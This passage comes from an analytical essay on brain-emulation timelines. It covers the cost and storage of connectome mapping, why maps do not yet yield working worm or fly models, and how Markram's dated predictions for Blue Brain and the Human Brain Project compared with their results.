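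Imaging is further along than tracing. The Science Museum's *the most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* quotes a researcher saying his colleagues could already show a centimetre-sized section of a mouse hemisphere at the same resolution as the cubic millimetre. The US National Institutes of Health is funding several feasibility projects before anyone attempts the entire mouse brain, and the Allen Institute leads one of the centres. In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 grant for mapping complete vertebrate brains, including the mouse's.

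The next complete maps will probably be of fish. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* names larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny relative, as the male fly team's next targets. Researchers have already imaged and traced several larval zebrafish brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues reported in 2025 that proofreading was under way. Google has started work on a small section of mouse brain. Januszewski and Rieger, whose team built PATHFINDER, still describe whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach". That is hard to reconcile with a five-year plan unless one expects the other methods to mature very quickly.

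### Storing the images

*The Mind of a Mouse* puts the data for a complete mouse map at about one exabyte (a million terabytes). The cubic millimetre of visual cortex produced 1.6 petabytes, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 0.8 exabytes. Wellcome estimated about half an exabyte. Resolution explains much of the spread, since halving the width of each three-dimensional pixel multiplies the data by eight. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) estimated that a mouse brain would need only 0.11 exabytes with pixels 15 nanometres wide.

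Google and its partners mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex, which took 1.4 petabytes of data, according to Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives the volume of a human brain as 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At that rate, mapping a whole human brain would take 1.7 zettabytes (1,700 exabytes). Moravec's larger figure for the brain's volume would raise the total to 2.1 zettabytes, and higher resolution could easily raise it to 2.8.

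Payne says storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's budget for the whole project. At the same price per byte, storing the images of a human brain would cost more than $3 trillion. The finished wiring diagram would take up about 2 petabytes by the estimate given earlier, roughly a millionth of the size of the images. Payne therefore proposes to process the images as they arrive and keep a compressed version. But researchers who discard the originals can't trace them again when better software appears.

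### The price of a human map

At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, a human map would cost

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times \$100 = \$8.6 \text{ trillion}.$$

To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 1.2 cents per neuron. Schons's figure for a mouse comes to $1.43 per neuron, and at that rate a human map would cost $123 billion. Payne cites a lower possible figure of $10 million for each additional mouse once the equipment exists. That is 14 cents per neuron, which would still put a human map at $12 billion.

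These figures may be too low, because microscopes have to scan the brain's whole volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Wellcome's plan for the mouse used 20 electron microscopes for five years. At that rate, a human brain would need 48,000 microscopes for the same five years, and the imaging alone would cost around $700 billion. Even if proofreading were free, a $1 billion human map would need much cheaper imaging.

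Barcoding requires neurons to make the marker proteins while they are alive, so a human donor would need viruses delivered to nearly every neuron before death. In the mouse pilot, each protein appeared in only about 20% of cells. A project that scans people who died without this treatment would have to rely on shape alone, as PATHFINDER does.

The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 40 years, halving roughly every five and a half years. If Schons is right and the mouse map is finished in 2031, a $1 billion human map would then need another seven halvings, which would take until about 2069 at the historical rate, or 2045 if costs halved every two years. A $10 billion budget would bring those dates forward by 18 and seven years, respectively. Starting from today's $100 and keeping to the historical rate gives a date in the 2090s for the $1 billion map. Even this wide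 range could be wrong, because the historical rate comes from only two data points, in animals with very different neurons.

### Why labour estimates age quickly

In a 2017 review, Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis estimated that mapping an adult fly brain would take about 500 to 5,000 person-years of manual labour. Seven years later, mapping a female fly's brain had taken 33. As a forecast, the estimate was 15 to 150 times too high, although it may have been accurate for the manual methods it described. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years also assumed "today's technology", and within two years PATHFINDER had reduced the projected labour to a few thousand person-years.

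These errors are likely to run in one direction because software can learn from every correction a proofreader makes. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps and trained a single model on them. *Autoproof* used proofreading data in a similar way and reports getting 90% of the value of one proofreading task at 80% lower cost. A forecast that multiplies today's hours per neuron by the number of neurons leaves out this improvement, and a larger brain gives the software more time to improve before the work is finished.

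The same reasoning doesn't apply to microscopes or disks, because mapping flies doesn't make them cheaper. It also doesn't justify taking a developer's schedule at face value. In December 2024 Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years and promised a paper on the method for early 2025. E11 Bio released the full details of the method in October 2025. Its plan for the mouse requires the mapped volume to grow about tenfold every year until the end of 2029.

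## When a brain map becomes a working model

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough for an ordinary laptop to simulate. Biologists spent 15 years mapping its wiring and published the map in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has produced a validated emulation of the worm. A forecast therefore needs a separate date for the step from a map to a working model.

### What the map leaves out

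In its simplest form, a connectome is a table of numbers. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes the fly's table as having about 139,000 rows and columns, one for each neuron, with numbers showing how strongly each pair connects. Most entries are zero. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that such a table gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of the two cells. Synapse strength matters because ten strong synapses may drive a neuron harder than thirty weak ones.

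Electron microscopes also show little of a neuron's chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line the membrane. Software can often infer which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether its synapses excite or inhibit other neurons. Modellers have to take values for the other properties from earlier experiments, fit them to data or guess them.

Some signals don't travel through synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant cells, and biologists have matched them with receptors in 461 pairings. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicated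 outside their synapses.

A map also shows the brain at only one moment, so it doesn't contain the rules by which synapses change. A model without those rules couldn't learn to approach smells associated with food, as worms do.

Combining data from different animals causes further errors. The 1986 map was a composite of five worms, and later work found that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Ideally, researchers would record a worm's activity and then map the same worm, but such datasets are very rare.

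### Why recordings are not enough

The obvious remedy is to record a living brain and adjust the model until it matches. The trouble is that many different models can match the same recording. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and the model predicts C's activity from theirs:

$$C(t) = w_A A(t) + w_B B(t).$$

If A and B always fire together in the recording, then $A(t) = B(t)$, and the equation becomes

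$$C(t) = (w_A + w_B)\,A(t).$$

The recording determines only the sum of the two strengths. If the sum is 5, the strengths could be 2 and 3, or 5 and 0, or 9 and −4, in which case B inhibits C. All three models fit the recording perfectly, but they predict different responses in C when A fires without B. A longer recording won't help if the two neurons keep firing together. But an experimenter who activates A alone can measure $w_A$ directly and subtract it from the sum to find $w_B$.

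The usual tool is optogenetics, which genetically modifies neurons so that light switches them on or off. A worm has 302 neurons, so stimulating each one in turn for a second would take five minutes. The same procedure would take 39 hours for a fly and about 2,700 years for a human, even if it were safe and somebody could record the results.

Recording the results is already difficult in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain only if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once, which nobody has managed in any organism. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the best coverage at about 80% of neurons in larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm, 2% in the mouse and 1% in the fruit fly. For humans it is close to zero. Unrecorded neurons cause the same ambiguity as before, since one that drives both A and C can make them look connected.

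Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not happen until late this century, if at all. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to measure everything in small animals, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and apply those rules to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that such rules exist or that they would hold in mammals.

### Forty years of worm models

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm *C. elegans*, from its ion channels to its behaviour. The software can model each neuron as a single point or as many compartments, and the neurons' output drives a simulated body. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the developers had to estimate how the others behave from related channels in other species.

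The simulated worm can crawl. In the version the team described in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the body but received none back, so they had no feedback on what the body was doing. The simulated worm also couldn't follow a scent, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn.

OpenWorm's record is weaker evidence against emulation than it looks. Biologists first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and recording from many neurons in a moving worm was barely possible when the project began. OpenWorm also had little money. Stephen Larson, who led the project for years, argued in 2021 that the field needed a dedicated institute because no single laboratory had all the necessary skills. The last 40 years are a better guide to how long emulating the worm takes with scattered effort than to how long a well-funded team would need.

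BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team introduced in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its simulated worm senses its surroundings, moves, and senses the result. It wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. But the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Its developers checked five of those 136 against recordings from single cells and assigned values to the others by type. They then adjusted the synapses until the network reproduced the correlations in recordings of real worms, without requiring each synapse to agree with the known chemistry, so the close match mainly shows that the fitting worked. The wiring does contribute to the simulated worm's movement, which was disrupted when the developers removed the model's synapses and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells).

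A different approach ignores the wiring. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of neural network on the first half of each recording from 284 worms, then tested how well they predicted the neurons' activity in the second half. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. For one kind of network, each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend held, extending the forecasts to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

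### How the fly model works and what its 91% means

The most successful model built from a connectome so far is of the adult fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave all 127,400 neurons the same simple integrate-and-fire model:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})}{20\text{ ms}}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5\text{ ms}}.$$

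Here $v$ is a neuron's voltage and $g$ is the input it has recently received. When a neuron fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds, then raises $g$ in each of its targets by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same time to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers tuned only the 0.275 figure. The other numbers came from the connectome, from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter, or from earlier studies.

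Every neuron in the model is silent until the user activates some of them. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that detect sugar, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the signal reached MN9 in only one of 100 runs, which is good evidence that the measured wiring matters.

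They also tested predictions on living flies. In the largest test they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model's predictions depend on how strongly it activates each type, and these results are for 50 spikes a second:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

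The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types did nothing, so always predicting no movement would have scored 87%. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types the model predicted would extend the proboscis did so, although it missed four others. At 200 spikes a second, it made five more false predictions of movement.

Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the 106-type screen. Most of the predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues warn that the predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The tests also cover only two circuits, for starting to feed and for grooming the antennae. Even strong activation of the sugar neurons produces activity in just 455 neurons, under 0.4% of the model.

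Some of the model's predictions were new. Biologists had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The failures are just as useful. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, possibly by inhibiting a neuron that itself holds back the feeding circuit. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to inhibit. It also failed on another cell type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

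The model has enough neurons, a measured connectome, and spiking point neurons, as the minimal definition of emulation given earlier requires. It falls short on cell types because its neurons differ only in whether they are excitatory or inhibitory.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, grooming itself and eating. Its chief executive claimed "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). That number matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, which tested a brain model without a body. If the number comes from that paper, it doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves. Futurism reported 95%, which matches the score on the 106-type screen.

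Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful. The company connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body in a real fly, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". The developers chose by hand how each neuron the program reads affects the body. The program also feeds activity from a published model of the fly's visual system into the brain model, but Eon calls that activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

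Controllers in the body model then carry out the instructions. Their developers had already trained them to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this work, and Eon simulated none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model and produce a very similar video. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly.

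The obvious way to answer him would be to shuffle the connections, as the 2024 study did, and see whether the virtual fly still behaves normally. Outsiders could not run this test with what Eon released in March. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company published code for the brain model, an earlier form of which was already public, but not the new link between brain and body.

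Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, wrote that the mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind". This seems wrong for at least two reasons. Nobody has a map of a mouse brain, and even the fast, cheap mapping plan described earlier would not finish until 2031. Mice also depend more on learning than flies do. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies and accounts for much of what their brains do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian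 cortex does. By 2028 Eon could perhaps run a network with as many neurons as a mouse brain, but it would have to invent most of the wiring.

### The September 2026 demonstrations

After researchers released the male fly connectome, programmers posted videos of "fly brains" playing Beat Saber (a rhythm game), running Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Tom's Hardware also reported one playing Super Mario 64. Mineault looked for the projects' code and concluded that most of those whose source he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

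The Beat Saber project's developer said its model had trained on a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of visual input. In effect, it had memorised one sequence of moves. Other programmers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or let training adjust the connectome itself. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases, because the training could have produced the behaviour with other wiring.

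The new map could still allow better models. It includes the nerve cord, which was missing from the map Eon used, so modellers can now try to follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons without a hand-made link between them. Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### How to check a claimed emulation

The field still has no agreed success criteria, although the Carboncopies Foundation has called for them. The table below applies five checks to Eon's fly as the company described it in March 2026.

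| Check | What to look for | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons | At least 90% of the brain, and any other part that the claim covers | About 140,000, nearly the whole brain, but no nerve cord |
| Source of the wiring | Connections measured in a real animal | Measured within the brain; chosen by hand between brain and body |
| Held-out activity | Correct predictions of recordings that nobody used to build or tune the model | None published for the embodied fly |
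| Response to perturbation | The same changes as in a living animal when one activates or silences neurons | Tested in 2024 for the brain model alone |
| Untrained behaviour | Realistic responses to situations that the developers did not prepare for | None shown; the body's controllers had learned to walk in advance |

Eon's fly does well on the first check and partly passes the second. The perturbation results are real, but they come from the 2024 model, and attaching a body did not add to them. The demonstration combines existing simulations, and Eon's technical post describes it in much the same way.

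On held-out data, a model should outperform both a program that predicts no change and a copy of itself with shuffled wiring. The first comparison is needed because neural activity changes slowly in many recordings, so predicting no change can score well over short periods. Common tests would also let outsiders compare models. ZAPBench already does this for larval zebrafish by testing how well programs forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons. Matching held-out activity is still not enough, because A and B may fire together in the test recording as well. The perturbation check therefore matters more.

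The behaviour check is the easiest one for a wrong model to pass. In the worm-and-fly hybrid described earlier, training made a fly's body walk using a worm's connectome. A judge should therefore choose the new situations after the developers have frozen the model.

### Whether this step can have a date

One view is that researchers mostly lack data, and that money can buy it. The Allen Institute, whose scientist Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report, said in May 2026 that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly could take three to eight years. That would be between 2029 and 2034, with a human emulation likely a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so spending could grow a lot. The worm forecasts allow a rough estimate of the price. Recording 8,400 worms for 16 minutes each would take 2,240 hours,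 and Schons estimates that an hour of neural recording costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. At $10,000 an hour, the total would be about $22 million.

The opposing view is that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, so nobody can list the measurements to buy. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call this a central unresolved question. They also note that no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, even though experiments suggest these shape how signals travel. If the models are missing a mechanism, recording thousands more worms might improve short-term predictions without ever producing an emulation. Preserving Hope predicts years of slow work on single cells before anyone can truthfully claim to have uploaded a fly, and says that many fly neuroscientists had thought the goal was decades away.

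The first view better explains why the worm has taken so long. But its dates depend on the current list of missing data being nearly complete, and there is little evidence that it is. Other neuroscientists are much less optimistic. In the survey cited at the start, their median estimate for the worm alone was 2045, at least 11 years after the Allen Institute's range for two animals with hundreds of times as many neurons.

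Worm experiments could narrow the disagreement fairly cheaply. Researchers could give their models more and more recordings and perturbation data, and track the errors on experiments left out of that data. If the errors kept falling, the remaining work would look more like something a funder could schedule. If they levelled off while the models still mispredicted the effects of perturbations, the models would probably lack some necessary detail that more data of the same kind would not supply. Success in the worm would only partly resolve the disagreement for humans, because many worm neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and because nobody can record a human brain thoroughly enough to repeat the procedure.

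## Announced dates for brain simulation and what followed

Several people have named dates for a simulated brain. The best-documented case is the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who told a conference audience in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He was later promised about €1 billion for the project, but lost control of it after other neuroscientists revolted. Ten years after his prediction, his team had a model of part of a mouse brain.

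### How Blue Brain built its cortex

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using a Blue Gene supercomputer from IBM. He first aimed to simulate a rodent's neocortical column, a group of about 10,000 neurons that some neuroscientists regard as the repeating unit of the cortex. *InSilico* (Hutton, 2021), a documentary shot over ten years, describes the rest of the plan, which was to simulate a whole mouse brain, then a monkey's, then a human's.

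Markram (2009) explained the method in *A brain in a supercomputer*. His laboratory had spent 15 years cataloguing the cells of the cortex and had turned tens of thousands of neurons into three-dimensional digital models. Software packed these models into a column, where their branches crossed at millions of points, each a possible synapse. The team then added equations for the electrical behaviour of neurons and synapses, put each neuron on its own processor and ran the simulation. One early large run took eight hours to simulate four seconds of activity, or 7,200 times longer than a brain would take.

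Nobody had checked in real tissue which crossings between neurons were synapses. Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, told Hutton that the model's neurons had realistic electrical properties but its connections were "highly unrealistic". Markram thought he could do without most of the measurements. When his team moved the neurons or changed their shapes, individual circuits changed but the overall wiring pattern stayed the same. He took this to mean that general rules could fill the gaps, and said the challenge was to find the fewest measurements needed to reconstruct the brain.

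This was a scientific bet, and it also made the target easier. The model combined cells from many animals, and Idan Segev, one of Markram's collaborators, asked on camera whose brain it would be. A brain built this way would not be a copy of any particular one, so Markram's ten-year promise was less demanding than whole brain emulation as defined at the start.

### The arithmetic behind "within 10 years"

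Markram said in the talk that simulating the neocortex takes only "a handful of equations" and "a very big computer", with about one laptop's worth of computing per neuron. If so, going from a 10,000-neuron column to a human brain would take 8.6 million times as much computing. That is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{8.6 \times 10^{10}}{10^4}\right) \approx 23 \text{ doublings}.$$

Price-performance would have to double about every five months to fit 23 doublings into ten years. At the 1.7-year doubling time used earlier, those doublings would take 39 years, until about 2048. A budget 1,000 times larger would still leave 13 doublings, or 22 years. So the date was too early even by Markram's own account of what the work required, unless he expected to simulate each neuron with much less computation.

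He closed the talk by promising to send a hologram to speak at TED in ten years if the project succeeded. The hologram was presumably a joke, but it was the only part of the promise that anyone could have checked without dispute over whether it had been kept.

### From the flagship grant to the protest letter

In October 2010 Markram and his partners proposed a much larger effort, the Human Brain Project, to the European Commission. The proposal's main goal was to "pave the way" to simulating the complete human brain. It described a sequence of models from rats to humans, and computers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest of the day, but gave no date for completing the simulation.

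Markram said that in ten years the project could rebuild the human brain in a computer, down to its individual cells, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* noted in 2013 that he had been saying "within a decade" for years.

The Human Brain Project won one of two flagship grants in January 2013 and began that October. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) put the planned budget at €1.19 billion over ten years, spread across 113 partner organisations.

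Within a year, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee drew up a plan for the second phase that dropped a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories. In response, 154 neuroscientists issued the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* on 7 July 2014. They objected to the project's narrow approach and poor governance, asked for a tougher review, and wanted the money moved to ordinary research grants if the review failed. They also pledged to boycott the project's partner schemes. By Hutton's count, more than 800 scientists eventually signed.

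The letter warned that the project might fail to meet its goals, but it didn't dispute the ten-year date. Zach Mainen, one of the organisers, came closer to disputing it in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. He said the project had no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works, contrary to how its backers had promoted it.

Markram was unmoved, and at the project's summit that year he told Hutton that anyone who doubted there would be "an exquisitely detailed reconstruction of the mouse brain" in four years had their head in the sand. He expected a reconstruction of the human brain to follow in the same way.

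The project's board agreed to mediation. In February 2015 it voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body, and Markram lost the leadership. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) lists the mediators' scientific recommendations, the first of which was to define "concrete and achievable" objectives reachable in the time the project had. The project brought cognitive neuroscience back and put more of its effort into shared software and data. Markram returned to Blue Brain, which the Swiss government continued to fund.

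### What the projects produced

In October 2015, Blue Brain published its main result, a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat's cortex. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons. The simulated tissue reproduced electrical activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. The neuroscientist Cori Bargmann called the paper a tour de force but said such simulations were in their infancy. Mainen said the only striking thing about it was the amount of work.

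The models kept growing. Schons mentions a partial rat brain with 4.2 million neurons, and by 2019 Blue Brain had a model of the mouse neocortex with 10 million, about a seventh of the neurons in a whole mouse brain. That is a thousandfold increase in ten years, and another 13 years at the same pace would reach the human count in 2032. This is a weak argument that Markram was late but not absurd, because neuron counts were never the main obstacle, as LineShine's human-scale network with its generated wiring has since shown.

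The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Scientific American reports that it received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. That EU figure is probably right, because the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* says the total includes partners' contributions, though Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding.

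The money did produce useful things. The project's atlas maps about 200 regions of the human brain and allows for differences between people. Its researchers also built a map of about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses in part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. A French trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether personal brain models can help surgeons find where seizures start. EBRAINS, the project's online platform for data and simulation tools, won a further €38 million to run until 2026.

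The Human Brain Project's defenders say that these tools were always the goal. *The Atlantic* argued in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* that the project had rebranded itself as a software effort after the revolt. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, replied that the founders had proposed a research infrastructure from the outset. The 2010 proposal largely supports her, since its opening sentence is about building the technologies needed to simulate the brain. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, also defends large projects that gather data without a single grand target. Markram's explanation is that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind one vision.

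Pipa and colleagues are enthusiastic too, though the Commission both funded the project and commissioned their assessment. Even they say that work on linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour is still at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, called its output "fragmented and mosaic-like".

Both accounts can be right because they concern different promises. The infrastructure exists, but the brain that Markram said would exist by 2023 does not. A forecaster has to score the claim about the brain because it had a date.

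### The record of dated claims

In *The Singularity Is Near*, published in the same years, Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading a person. He reached that date largely by extrapolating the growth of computing, as he had when he predicted the $1,000 computer that is now overdue.

The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative to achieve immortality in stages. Smithsonian's *Building a Human Brain* describes the first stage as controlling robots by thought, which people with paralysis have since done with robotic arms. Itskov thought surgeons could transplant a human brain into a synthetic body within ten years, and that a hologram-like body could host an artificial brain within thirty. The initiative's timetable scheduled the transfer of a personality into an artificial brain, the step most like emulation, for between 2030 and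 2035.

Some forecasts were more cautious. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modeling the brain's electrical activity provided enough detail. Randal Koene told Tech Brew in 2019 that he would be astonished by even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, but also if the human brain had not been emulated within a century.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | What existed by then |
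|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A person uploaded | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation possible, if electrical models are enough | 2050 | Not yet due |
| Markram, 2009 | A human brain "within 10 years" | 2019 | A model of the mouse neocortex with 10 million neurons |
| Itskov, about 2012 | A human brain transplanted into a synthetic body | About 2022 | No such transplant |
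| Itskov, about 2012 | An artificial brain in a hologram-like body | About 2042 | Not yet due |
| Markram, for the Human Brain Project, 2013 | The human brain simulated at a cellular level | 2023 | An atlas, software tools and models of brain regions |
| Markram, 2014 | A detailed reconstruction of the whole mouse brain | 2018 | Partial models, with generated wiring |
| Koene, 2019 | No mouse upload before the first date; a human one by the second | 2039 and 2119 | Not yet due |

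The four claims whose deadlines have passed all failed. Three are Markram's, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to three independent tests. Between 2009 and 2013 he also postponed his date for the human brain by four years, so it remained just as far away.

### Why the dates were wrong

One explanation is that people expected everything else to advance on the same schedule as computing. This fits Kurzweil well, but it fits Markram less well because his date was too early even for the hardware, and he knew about the missing data and had a theory of how to do without it.

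Christof Koch had called Markram's claims ridiculous. But after he later reviewed Blue Brain for the Swiss government, he told Hutton that, given the progress of computers, it was not implausible that people would be able to simulate a human brain by 2030.

The hardware has since improved enough to test the idea. In 2013 the Human Brain Project stated on its website that an exascale computer built with current technology would draw about a gigawatt, according to The Register's *Euro boffins plan supercomputer to SIMULATE HUMAN BRAIN* (2013). LineShine is faster than that and draws 42 megawatts. It is also roughly a thousand times as fast as the largest machines of 2010, as the proposal required. The computer arrived a few years late, and there is still no simulation of a human brain. Expecting hardware to set the pace therefore explains how some people arrived at their dates better than it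 explains why those dates failed. In 2019 Markram lacked a measured wiring diagram and the rules for turning it into a working model.

A separate problem was the lack of an agreed test. The 2010 proposal included a "litmus test" that compared the models with experimental data, but it set no threshold for a good match and named no judge. Seung asked Hutton how anyone would know if the simulated activity were wrong. Hutton suggested connecting the model to a virtual rat and seeing whether it could get through a maze. Seung replied that the project still had no milestones to show it was heading in the right direction. There was similar confusion over IBM's cat-scale run. Markram dismissed the work as a scam, but it won IBM the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*

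Blue Brain's staff had milestones for size. Eilif Muller, one of its scientists, kept a bottle of champagne in his desk for the first circuit of 10 million cells, and the model had reached that size by 2019, the year he left. The team also tried for years to put its simulated tissue in a virtual mouse that could run a maze, but by the end of filming it still had no whole mouse brain in a body that could do anything. Later, the Human Brain Project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. The most notable were for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it, and a project can meet targets like these without getting any closer to a simulated brain.

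Vague tests of success did not cause the delays in brain simulation, though. Itskov missed his date for a brain transplant, even though a transplant is easy to recognise. Vagueness matters more while a project is running, because outsiders then find it hard to judge how much work is left.

The remaining factor is the funding contest, in which the European Commission narrowed 23 proposals to six finalists and then two winners, each of which would get up to €1 billion over ten years. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the Human Brain Project would have won without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) also attributes the project's trouble mainly to Brussels rather than to Markram's management.

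The contest may well have rewarded a bold promise, but it didn't create Markram's. He gave his ten-year date more than a year before he submitted the proposal, and the proposal itself left the date out. The need for a grant doesn't explain Kurzweil's prediction either, since his book didn't require one. The contest probably mattered mainly because it turned Markram's optimism into a project with about 500 researchers.

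Muller remembered the promise as conditional on getting enough money, but the talk included no such condition. The project would have missed the date even with full funding. It fell about €400 million short of €1 billion, while the lowest price given earlier for a map of one human brain was $12 billion.

Markram may also have meant his dates partly to motivate people. His son is autistic, and he told Hutton that one has to "put an urgency onto something" to make it happen. Near the end of the film, he and his colleagues haggle over whether to talk about 2030 or 2050, until someone offers 2040 as a compromise. People don't usually settle a forecast that way. If a date is meant to motivate a team or impress an audience, there is little reason to expect it to be accurate, and a forecaster should give it much less weight than one worked out from the remaining tasks.

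### The dates nobody remembers

The table is a poor sample of what experts believed. After college, Hutton wanted to make a documentary about neuroscience, but every scientist he could find said the deepest answers might be centuries away, and he thought that would make a dull film. Then he saw Markram's talk, one online copy of which shows nearly 1.5 million views. Hutton didn't make a film about the scientists who said "centuries", and their forecasts mostly went unrecorded.

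Suppose that in 2009 a hundred neuroscientists had each named a date, with five saying ten years and the rest saying more than fifty. If reporters had quoted only the five, every published forecast would have failed by 2019, while the other 95 would still be open. The failure rate in a list like this one is therefore weak evidence about neuroscientists in general.

A second bias is that short forecasts come due first, so any early count consists mostly of the boldest claims. Sandberg and Bostrom could still be right, and nobody can score any part of Koene's forecast until 2039 unless a mouse upload arrives sooner. People also forget the forecasts that were correct. Moravec's late-1970s date for a fast enough supercomputer was right, but it gets far less attention than the hologram that never appeared.

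Surveys avoid the first bias because they include people who would never have volunteered a date. In the survey of neuroscientists cited at the start, the median estimate for a human emulation was about 2125, a century later than the dates that made headlines. That estimate may still be inaccurate, since most neuroscientists have no experience forecasting technology either.

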